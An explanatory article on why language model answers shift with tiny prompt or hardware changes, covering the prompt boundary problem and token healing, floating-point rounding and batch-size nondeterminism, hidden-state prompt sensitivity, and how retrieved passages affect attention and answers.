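| Prompt | In the kingdom of the blind, the | In the kingdom of the blind, the␣ |
| Last tokens of the prompt | "," "␣the" | "," "␣the" "␣" |
| Token that continues the proverb | "␣one" | "one" |
| Probability of that token | 0.98 | 0.0000005 |
| What GPT-2 wrote | one-eyed man is king. | ills of the world are seen … |

The trailing space made the right word about two million times less likely. During training, the tokenizer always split "the one" into "␣the" and "␣one", so GPT-2's training data contained almost no examples of a lone space token followed by "one".

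The last token of a prompt therefore represents its characters and also implies that the tokenizer did not merge them with whatever comes next, as *The Art of Prompt Design* (Lundberg and Ribeiro, 2023) explains. When that token is a lone space, nearly every ordinary word becomes less likely to come next, because the tokenizer would have merged the space with the word.

Cook quotes a writer who ran into the problem while getting language models to play chess. Open models played much worse when the list of moves in the prompt ended with "2. " than when it ended with "2." and the model generated the space itself.

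Characters other than spaces can cause the same problem. Lundberg and Ribeiro asked a small open model, StableLM, to continue a web address that broke off after "http:". The model wrote a space before the two slashes, which makes the address invalid. In StableLM's vocabulary, "://" is a single token, so a colon on its own suggests that no slashes follow. When the prompt stopped at "http", the model completed the address correctly.

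They also found that about 70% of the model's 10,000 most common tokens begin a longer token. Most of these cases should be harmless in English. A prompt that ends in "the" makes "then" less likely, but hardly anyone who stops after "the" wants the model to finish the word "then".

### The general case

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that uses only two letters. The training data consist of the texts AA, AB and BB in equal parts, and the vocabulary has the tokens A, B and AB.

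| Text | Share of the training data | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/3 | A, A |
| AB | 1/3 | AB |
| BB | 1/3 | B, B |

Two of the texts begin with the letter A. One continues with A and the other with B, so B should follow the letter A half the time. But the model receives tokens, and only AA begins with the token A. After that token, a perfectly trained model gives B a probability of zero. With an empty prompt, the same model would produce AB a third of the time. The prompt "A" excludes AB because it forces a token boundary between the two letters.

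Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, state the general condition for this prompt boundary problem. It can arise whenever

encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) ≠ encode(prompt + continuation)

Here "encode" is the tokenizer, and the plus sign joins two sequences. The left side is the sequence the model has to produce, and the right side is the sequence that appeared in its training data. In the proverb, the left side ends with two tokens, "␣" and "one", while the right side ends with the single token "␣one".

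### The space before an answer letter

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how much this matters in multiple-choice tests. Many such tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and count the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Some published studies include the space after the colon in the prompt and compare the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". Others attach the space to the letter and compare "␣A", "␣B", "␣C" and "␣D".

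The paper compared the two conventions on 15 open-weight models and the 14,042 questions of MMLU. All 15 models scored higher when the space and the letter formed one token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. Most of the gains were small, with a median of 0.7 percentage points. The largest was 2.5 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 61.5% to 63.9%.

The difference of up to 11 points in the paper's abstract comes from one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, whose score on another test rose from 63.3% to 75.0%. The paper's text gives the test as HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most natural continuation, but its full results list these scores under TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions.

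The convention also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% when the space was part of the letter's token.

One of the paper's variations works as a control. When the options were labeled with numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% under both conventions. Its tokenizer always puts a space and a digit in separate tokens, so the model received the same tokens both times.

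These effects are small compared with the two-million-fold drop in the proverb, probably because the scoring program compares the option letters only with one another. A lone space may make all four letters much less likely, but as long as it affects them about equally, the same letter still ranks first.

The choice of convention also affected calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match its results. If a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. To measure the deviation, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by probability and computed the expected calibration error:

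ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and confidence is the average probability the model gave to the answers in the bin. Putting the space in the letter's token lowered the error from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B and from 2.6 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. It improved calibration in 12 of the 15 models, but the error rose from 3.9 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

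Llama 3.1 8B still showed a 1.9-point difference in accuracy after seeing five solved examples in the matching format. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the difference was no longer significant. It scored 69.6% with the space in the prompt and 70.1% with the space in the letter's token. Its calibration error was still lower with the space in the letter's token, at 3.8 points compared with 6.4. The paper attributes the smaller accuracy difference to the right letter being easier to identify once the reasoning is written out.

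The widely used testing program lm-eval avoids this problem by moving any trailing space from the prompt into the answer, as its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

### Languages without spaces, compound words and code

People writing prompts in English can avoid the problem by ending with a complete word and no space, because the tokenizer would have split the text there anyway. Xu and colleagues studied cases where this rule fails because token and word boundaries differ. They call this the partial token problem, since the prompt ends partway through a token.

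Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a tokenizer can merge neighboring words into one token. The phrase 是一个 ("is a") is a single token in some vocabularies, and a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") splits that token. In German, one tokenizer splits *Eigelb* (egg yolk) into "E", "igel" and "b", although the word consists of *Ei* and *gelb*. In code, tokenizers merge punctuation marks that often occur together, such as "():".

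For seven tokenizers, the researchers counted how many word boundaries fall inside a token. In code, they counted the boundaries after punctuation marks.

| Text | Boundaries that fall inside a token |
|---|---|
| Chinese Wikipedia | 14–25% |
| German Wikipedia | 3–38% |
| Code in six languages, Gemma's tokenizer | 16–33% |
| Code in six languages, the other six tokenizers | 50–68% |

To measure the loss of accuracy, Xu and colleagues gave models a sentence or a piece of code to copy, along with the beginning of the copy. The beginning ended with a complete word, or with a punctuation mark in code, but in the middle of a token. They compared the results with those for a slightly shorter beginning that ended between two tokens. They counted an answer as accurate if the model's next characters were right.

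Switching from the shorter beginning to the longer one, which included more of the answer, lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 94% to 15% in Chinese, from 89% to 16% in German and from 88% to 5% in code. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points. The models often added a space or skipped a character, and sometimes they continued with a different phrase that meant the same thing, which counts as an error in a copying task. In translation and code completion, where several continuations can be acceptable, accuracy fell by 31 to 71 points.

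The researchers deliberately selected prompts that end inside a token, so these drops apply only to such prompts. How often such prompts occur in daily use depends partly on how often people ask a model to continue unfinished text. Programmers do this all the time when they use autocompletion, and they may pause anywhere, even in the middle of a name. The company behind the code editor Cursor described the problem in January 2025 and asked for solutions.

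Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a larger model has learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly and therefore assigns a lower probability to a split token continuing in the usual way.

English may lose some of its protection if tokenizers change. The SuperBPE tokenizer ignores spaces in the last phase of its construction, so phrases such as "by the way" become single tokens. Texts then need up to a third fewer tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model using it scored 4 points higher on average over 30 tasks. But a prompt that ends with "by the" can end inside a token. To prevent this in one common case, prompts ending in "Answer:", Liu and colleagues barred every token that contains a colon followed by a space.

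### Token healing and exact methods

The best-known fix is token healing, which Lundberg and Ribeiro described in 2023. The software removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a new one, allowing only tokens that begin with the removed characters. In the proverb, it removes the lone space. The most probable token that begins with a space is "␣one", so GPT-2 completes the proverb as before.

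Removing one token is not always enough. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Hello, worl", which ends with the tokens "␣wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" but leaves "␣wor", and the most probable next token that begins with "l" is "l" again. The model then writes "Hello, worlwide". To reach "␣world", the software would have to remove two tokens, and there is no way to tell in advance how many to remove.

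Exact methods consider every sequence of tokens whose text begins with the prompt, including those whose last token extends beyond it. In the two-letter example, the sequences for the prompt "A" are the token A and the token AB. Each has a probability of 1/3, so the next letter is B with probability

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2

which is the correct value. The difficulty is the number of sequences. For "Hello, worl" there are 36,608, although the one that ends in "␣world" accounts for 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable sequences at each step, which makes their fast version an approximation.

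Hayase and colleagues discard sequences that the tokenizer could never produce. Their exact method, ByteSampler, increased the average number of tokens the model had to process from 23.5 to 24.2. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects models, applied an earlier exact method to 40 examples, and the evaluation took several hours instead of a few minutes.

Xu and colleagues tried token healing and ByteSampler on their copying task. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-32B.

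| Prompt and method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends between tokens, no repair | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Ends inside a token, no repair | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Ends inside a token, token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Ends inside a token, ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Token healing recovers most of the loss, and ByteSampler recovers all of it. The repaired prompts can score higher than prompts that end between tokens because they contain slightly more of the text to copy. Three of ByteSampler's four authors also worked on this study, and copying is an easy task, so the perfect scores show only that the method removes the boundary problem.

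Developers can also address the problem by occasionally splitting tokens at random during training, so that the model sees unusual splits. DeepSeek did this with some punctuation tokens for its V3 model but did not publish a comparison with a model trained without it. According to Lundberg and Ribeiro, random splitting weakens the bias toward the usual tokens but does not remove it.

People who use a model through a company's servers may not be able to apply any of these repairs. Token healing needs direct access to the model, so Guidance's *Token healing* page lists only two supported backends, LlamaCpp and Transformers.

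### Effects that tokenization does not explain

The prompt boundary problem mostly doesn't affect chat models, because the software around them puts special tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. A space at the end of the message therefore cannot merge with the first word of the reply. Liu and colleagues write that the problem does not apply to such models at all. *Mind the Gap* could observe it in instruction-tuned models because the researchers had written "Answer:" into the model's reply, which ordinary users don't do.

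The boundary problem therefore probably doesn't explain why roughly 500 answers changed when Salinas and Morstatter added a trailing space to their prompts for ChatGPT, a chat model. Adding a space at the start of the prompt, farthest from the reply, changed slightly more answers. In both cases, the tokenizer explains why the model received a different input, but not why that difference changed some labels.

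Unusual cuts also seem to matter less in text that a model only has to read. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that models still recognize a word such as "cat" when it is split into single letters. A retrieved passage that breaks off mid-word should therefore do little harm through this mechanism, as long as other text follows it in the prompt.

A greeting adds a few tokens at the start of the prompt and leaves the end unchanged. Reordering a list gives the model almost the same tokens in a different order. Neither edit splits the token that the answer should begin with, so their effects must come from the model's own computation, where a small change can alter the answer if two possible answers are nearly tied.

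## Why can a tiny internal difference produce a different answer?

Under greedy decoding, even a tiny lead decides the next token. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits of 2.00 and 1.95 and all others are much lower. The softmax gives the two about 51% and 49%. If a small disturbance inside the model raises the second logit by 0.06, to 2.01, the model writes the second token. With logits of 2.00 and 0.00, the same increase only lowers the first token's share from 88.1% to 87.4%, and the output does not change.

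In general, if the logit gap is g and a disturbance changes it by δ, the token flips when

g + δ < 0

A near tie is a step where g is so small that even a tiny δ is enough to change the model's choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point from "eggs" to "butter" makes "butter" the more probable word.

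*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records a near tie between two words. A model answered the same question in two runs, which produced the same text up to a certain word. In one run, the model then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logit gap between the two words was 0.125 in the first case and practically zero in the second, so a shift of about an eighth of a logit changed the word.

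### How one token changes the rest

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so once two runs differ in one token, their inputs differ from that point on. The answers start the same and then diverge, although they may still reach the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues point out that replacing "the" with "that" need not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Long answers have more steps at which a flip can happen. If each step has a probability p of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in n steps is

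1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that the steps are independent. With p at 0.1%, the chance is 0.5% for a label of five tokens and 63% for a written solution of 1,000 tokens.

### Identical prompts with different answers

Some answers that flip after a prompt is edited may do so because the edit changed how the model processes the question. Repeating an identical prompt rules out that explanation. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight common tasks, with settings that should have made the outputs deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task. The gap between the best and worst possible performance, presumably calculated by taking the best or worst of the ten results for each question, reached 70%.

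GPT-5, a newer model, also produced a steady average but varying results on individual items. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), it wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three identical runs. About 96% of the test cases were valid each time, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid cases differed between runs. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so deliberate random sampling may account for part of this variation.

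### Why the order of additions matters

At temperature 0 there is no sampling, and the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round after every operation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format in wide use for language models, the next number after 1 is 1.0078. An example from Yuan and colleagues adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

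- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

With 32-bit numbers, both orders give 1.0043.

Computing a logit involves many sums with thousands of terms. A GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) saves time by splitting a long sum into parts, adding up the parts in parallel and then combining the results. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A different batch size changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the logits.

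In a September 2025 paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed different answers to the same prompt to server load, which varies unpredictably and changes the batch size. A user who sends a prompt twice can get two different answers because other people were using the service more heavily the second time. The company rejected a common explanation, which blamed the unpredictable order in which the GPU's parallel cores may finish, because a typical pass through a model contains hardly any operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

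Rounding differences matter most when no token is clearly the most likely. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the logit gap changes the leading token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points when p is 50%, but only 0.1 points when p is 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs, batch sizes and models, and found the same pattern, with significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible variation near 0 and 1. The variation was similar in size across models, so a model that usually gives one token a probability near 1, or that writes short answers, has steadier output even though its arithmetic is no more exact.

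### Twelve hardware settings

Yuan and colleagues measured how large these effects are by testing four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on math and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Each model answered every problem with greedy decoding under 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The researchers repeated the tests in three number formats. The table shows the results for one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

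| | bfloat16 | float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits stored after the point | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| MATH500: answers whose text differed between settings | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| MATH500: average position of the first difference | token 65 | token 395 | token 1,826 |
| MATH500: standard deviation of accuracy | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| AIME'24: standard deviation of accuracy | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |

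In bfloat16, changing the hardware or batch size altered the text of almost every answer, usually within the first hundred tokens. Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, seldom changed much. The 9-point figure highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from AIME'24, a math contest with only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. In six of the settings, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in bfloat16 and always 13 in 32-bit.

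The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24, but they also solved few of its problems, which left less room for variation. On MATH500, where all four models did better, the standard deviations in bfloat16 ranged from 0.8 to 1.6 points, and one of the reasoning models varied only slightly more than the others.

### At which steps flips happen

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) gave Wikipedia texts to Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, both one at a time and in batches of 32, using float16 numbers. They recorded which next token the model ranked first at 32,640 positions. Batching changed the top-ranked token at 62 of them, all where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Running each text alone a second time changed none, so the calculation is repeatable as long as the batch size stays the same.

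| Logit gap | Steps | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 (4.4%) |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 8,979 | 0 |
| Above 0.5 | 22,256 | 0 |

The limit of 0.05 applies only to float16. Bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision, so its rounding steps are eight times (2³) as large, and the disturbances were exactly eight times as large too. When the researchers compared formats on one GPU, they counted 45 flips in float16, 320 in bfloat16 and none in 32-bit.

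They also had a version of the model, running in bfloat16, answer school math problems. Half of the flips occurred at gaps of 0.125 (the gap between "know" and "have") or less, but some occurred at gaps as large as 0.5. About 0.65% of the steps flipped, and the answers averaged 119 tokens. The formula for long answers predicts at least one flip in 1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹, or 54%, of the answers. In the test, 53.8% of the answers differed between batch sizes.

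Such rates depend on details that papers rarely report. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the logit gap at 54% of the steps, while a batch of 32 never changed it. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect, so a test using only that length would have missed the problem. In the cases with no effect, the software happened to choose the same order of additions.

### Remedies and their costs

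The simplest remedy is to calculate with 32-bit numbers, which, according to Yuan and colleagues, doubles memory use and running time. Their own method, LayerCast, saves memory by storing the model's parameters in 16 bits, but still converts them to 32 bits before each calculation. Batch-invariant kernels are low-level routines that address the cause directly by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published a set of them, and LMSYS built on that work for its serving software, SGLang.

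Near ties also allow a cheaper approach. MarginGate, a 2026 method described by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, recomputes a step with a fixed order of additions only when the logit gap is small. Their own proposal changes the model itself. They add a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the gap falls below a chosen margin m:

loss = usual loss + max(0, m − g)

The penalty disappears once the gap exceeds m, so training leaves confident steps alone.

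| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | No flips in 32,640 steps | About twice the memory and time |
| LayerCast | Fewer than 3.4% of answers differ | 34% less memory than full 32-bit |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Identical output at every batch size | Up to about twice the time |
| MarginGate | Identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B | Rechecks 18.6% of steps |
| Margin training | 35% fewer flips | 2.9 points of accuracy |

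Margin training is the least convincing of these. It made near ties less common but did not make the remaining ones safer, because the rounding errors stayed the same size. The benefit also disappeared on tasks other than the one in the training data, and the researchers trained only models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

Averaging many answers is enough for someone who needs a reliable score rather than identical answers. Yuan and colleagues averaged the results of 64 randomly sampled answers to each AIME'24 problem. In bfloat16, the standard deviation between six hardware settings was 0.4 points, compared with 5.4 points for single greedy answers.

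Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism the goal. A fixed order of additions makes the model write "eggs" every time, although "butter" remains almost as probable, and a tester who sees only "eggs" never learns this. They report that models which looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the prompt was paraphrased or reordered. They accept that identical output is valuable for debugging and audits. Their argument is more a case against judging a model by a single answer than against deterministic software, since a server with a fixed order of additions can still sample tokens at random.

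Deterministic software makes a model give the same answer every time it receives an identical prompt. But when two possible next words are almost equally likely, adding a space to the prompt can still change which one the model picks.

### From rounding errors to edited prompts

Editing the prompt changes the calculation far more than rounding does, because the model starts from different tokens. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tries to explain mathematically why prompts with the same meaning lead to different probabilities.

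A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer turns the text into an updated set of hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, one list for each token. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two prompts at the same layer, and let log p(y) be the logarithm of the probability of the next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion treats log p(y) as a straight line near h₀:

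log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log p(y | h₀), gives the slope for each number in the hidden state, meaning how fast log p(y) changes when that number changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two such lists can't exceed the product of their lengths, or norms. This gives an upper bound:

|change in log p(y)| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the model moved prompts with the same meaning close together, the distance on the right would shrink toward zero, and the change in probability would have to shrink with it. Liu and Chu checked whether this happens in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70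 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this, and the bound rose through the layers in all 11 models. By contrast, an image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

The change can be small even when its upper bound is high. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (3, 4), which has a norm of 5. Moving the hidden state by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5, changes the log probability by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, which equals the upper bound. Moving it the same distance by (0.4, −0.3) leaves the log probability unchanged, because 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there are many directions that hardly affect a given token's probability.

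The straight-line approximation is reliable only for small distances, and the paper does not show that 70 is small. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they did not scale the language model's hidden states, so some of the growth may come from the states getting longer from layer to layer.

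### The steering test

An experiment that does not depend on the bound provides better evidence. Liu and Chu ran two versions of a prompt, replaced the hidden state of one with that of the other at a chosen layer, and let the model continue from there. They then measured the remaining difference between the two versions in the log probability of the right answer. The table shows the averages for Qwen 1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge.

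| Point of replacement | Difference in log probability | Corresponding ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | 12 to 1 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5 to 1 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 3 to 1 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2 to 1 |

In the top row, the right answer was typically 12 times as probable under one version as under the other, so the change can be large, at least in a small model. The other rows show that much of the difference passes through the replaced hidden state, which fits the theory. However, the method itself produces some of this effect, because making two calculations identical partway through is bound to bring their results closer. The later the replacement, the fewer layers remain in which they can separate again.

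The templates may also exaggerate the differences. Some of the 12 end with "Answer:", some with an instruction to reply with a letter, and some with the last option. When a template ends with the last option, a model may well begin its reply with a word instead of a letter, which is the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues described. This could also explain why, in all but two of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did.

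In the paper, typos usually moved the hidden states farthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and letter case, and then by replacing a few words with synonyms. Romanou and colleagues similarly found that typos hurt the scores of much larger models more than most rewordings did. The first paper's main text and appendix give opposite results for another comparison, between replacing a token and shifting the tokens' positions.

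### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for the instability in the way words combine. Their measure v is the log odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)). They hid some of the words in a question, recorded v, and repeated this for every possible combination of words. The interaction of two words is the part of v that appears only when both are visible. For the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, it is

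I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

If the four values are 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction is 1.2. Larger groups of words also have interactions, and all the interactions add up exactly to v for the full question.

The researchers then changed only small details of the template, such as capital letters and separators. One question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS" in the template, the model switched from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

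Across the test questions, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign when the answer changed, and at most 7% stayed about the same. Even when the answer did not change, most strong interactions were unstable. In the paper's examples, 60 to 80% of them reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two. Interactions can change while their sum stays nearly the same, just as hundreds of answers can change while accuracy stays the same. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that an edit had no effect inside the model.

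Qin and colleagues used this measure to compare 50 open-weight models. Four things went with greater stability:

- training the model to follow instructions
- a larger number of parameters within the same series
- a dense design, which uses all of the model's parameters for every token, instead of a mixture of experts, which uses only some
- worked examples in the prompt, with most of the gain coming from the first example

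All four mainly stabilized interactions among a few words and did little for interactions among many words, which were the least stable to begin with.

Part of that last contrast may come from the formula. The interaction of two words combines four measurements, and that of eight words combines 256. If each measurement has a small independent error, the typical error in the total is twice that of a single measurement for two words and 16 times for eight. The exact match with v also doesn't prove that the model works by combining words in this way, since any function of the visible words can be split up like this. The interactions describe where an edit's effect shows up, but whether the answer changes still depends on how close the runner-up was.

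### Comparing an edit with the noise floor

The number of answers that change after an edit has to be compared with the noise floor, the share that change when the same prompt is run again. Salinas and Morstatter did not report this floor, but it was probably no higher than 4.6%, the smallest change in their table, which came from adding a trailing space. A trivial edit should not make answers more stable than no edit. Rephrasing the question changed 8.5% of the answers, so noise probably can't account for roughly 4 percentage points or more of that change.

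The proper comparison needs several runs of both prompts. Take a question with two possible labels, and let a be the chance that the model answers "toxic" to the original prompt and b the chance that it does so after the edit. The chance that two runs disagree is

- 2a(1 − a) for two runs of the original prompt
- 2b(1 − b) for two runs of the edited prompt
- a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) for one run of each

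Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (a − b)². This is zero if the edit has no effect, however noisy the model is. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, a run of one prompt will disagree with a run of the other 42% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt disagree 33% of the time, averaged over the two prompts, so the edit adds 9 percentage points.

The runs should also alternate between the two prompts, because server load changes during the day, and Joshi and colleagues note that companies may update a model without changing its name. If all the unedited prompts run on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday, a difference in the answers could come from something else that changed overnight.

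Answers to the same prompt probably vary less between runs with the best current models, at least on easy questions like those of Kelly and colleagues, where GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly changed.

Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can get a noise floor of exactly zero by keeping the batch size fixed, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did. Even then, an added space can affect the answer through rounding, because it may lengthen the prompt by a token, and the prompt's length helps determine the order of additions. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit numbers would separate this effect from that of the changed input itself, since flips caused by rounding would disappear and the rest would remain.

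## Does every retrieved passage affect the answer?

In most language models, every passage in the prompt changes the probabilities of the possible answers, if only slightly, but far fewer passages change the answer itself. Whether a passage changes the answer depends largely on its content and on how the model is instructed to respond when the passages don't help.

### How a passage enters the calculation

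An attention head computes a score s for each token the model has already read, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the tokens' contributions:

output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here αⱼ is the weight of token j, and vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from that token. The exponential function is positive for every score, so every token visible to the head gets a weight above zero, including every token of an irrelevant passage.

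The weights add up to 1, so a passage also takes weight away from the rest of the prompt. If a prompt has only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, their weights are 88% and 12%. If a passage of 100 tokens that each score −2 is then added, each new token gets less than 0.4%, but together they get 37%, and the first token's weight falls to 55%.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *The Intrusion Pathway* when they put an irrelevant sentence before a question. They examined the attention heads in which the sentence most reduced support for the right answer. There, the sentence's own contribution mainly promoted words related to it, while the right answer lost support mostly because the question's words contributed less. When they stopped about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added context, the models regained 57% of the accuracy they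 had lost to distracting text in four tests.

Some models don't give every passage weight in every attention head. With sliding-window attention, a head attends only to the most recent tokens, and with sparse attention, it attends only to a selection of tokens. A passage outside that set has no weight in that head, although its content can still affect the answer indirectly, through other tokens or other layers.

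Software may also drop a passage before the model receives it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested a system whose prompt had room for about 452 tokens of retrieved text. The system also split the source texts into pieces and discarded very short ones. With pieces of 80 tokens, this alone made 23 of 500 questions unanswerable.

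Finally, a tiny weight can round to zero. The smallest positive number that the float16 format can represent is about 0.00000006. Even a larger contribution can be lost to rounding when the computer adds it to a much bigger number.

### Probabilities, wording and answers

To illustrate the effect on probabilities, Kukreja and colleagues placed different texts before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed.

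| Text before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the other logits stayed the same, a change of −2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" against any other token to a tenth of their previous value. The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as the false statement about Munich. "Berlin" may still have been the most probable token in every case, if its logit was far enough above the others. The study covers five open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions.

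An effect on the probabilities is the easiest to establish. A researcher runs the model once with the passage and once without it, compares the logits, and checks that the difference is larger than rounding could cause. To show an effect on the wording, the researcher needs several complete answers to each prompt, because the text can also vary between runs of the same prompt. To show an effect on the answer itself, the researcher also has to extract the final answer from each text and compare the results question by question, because average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change.

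Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long excerpts from Shakespeare's plays before difficult problems. The excerpts could shorten a model's reasoning even when its accuracy stayed the same. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash got 89.6% right with and without the excerpts, but its reasoning was about 16% shorter with them. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shortened its reasoning by about two thirds, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%.

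A follow-up experiment ruled out the possibility that the reasoning had simply taken a different course from the start. The researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by another model, Qwen3-32B, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. It also wrote "but" and "wait" less often, which suggests that it checked its work less. The reasoning mentioned the plays only briefly, if at all, to dismiss them as irrelevant. A model's remark that a passage is irrelevant is therefore poor evidence that the passage had no effect.

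### Relevant, distracting and random passages

According to *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark for understanding documents, Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant text easily distracts language models. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues found that some off-topic documents can even improve answers. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 study, passages that resembled the question without answering it made answers worse, while random passages did not.

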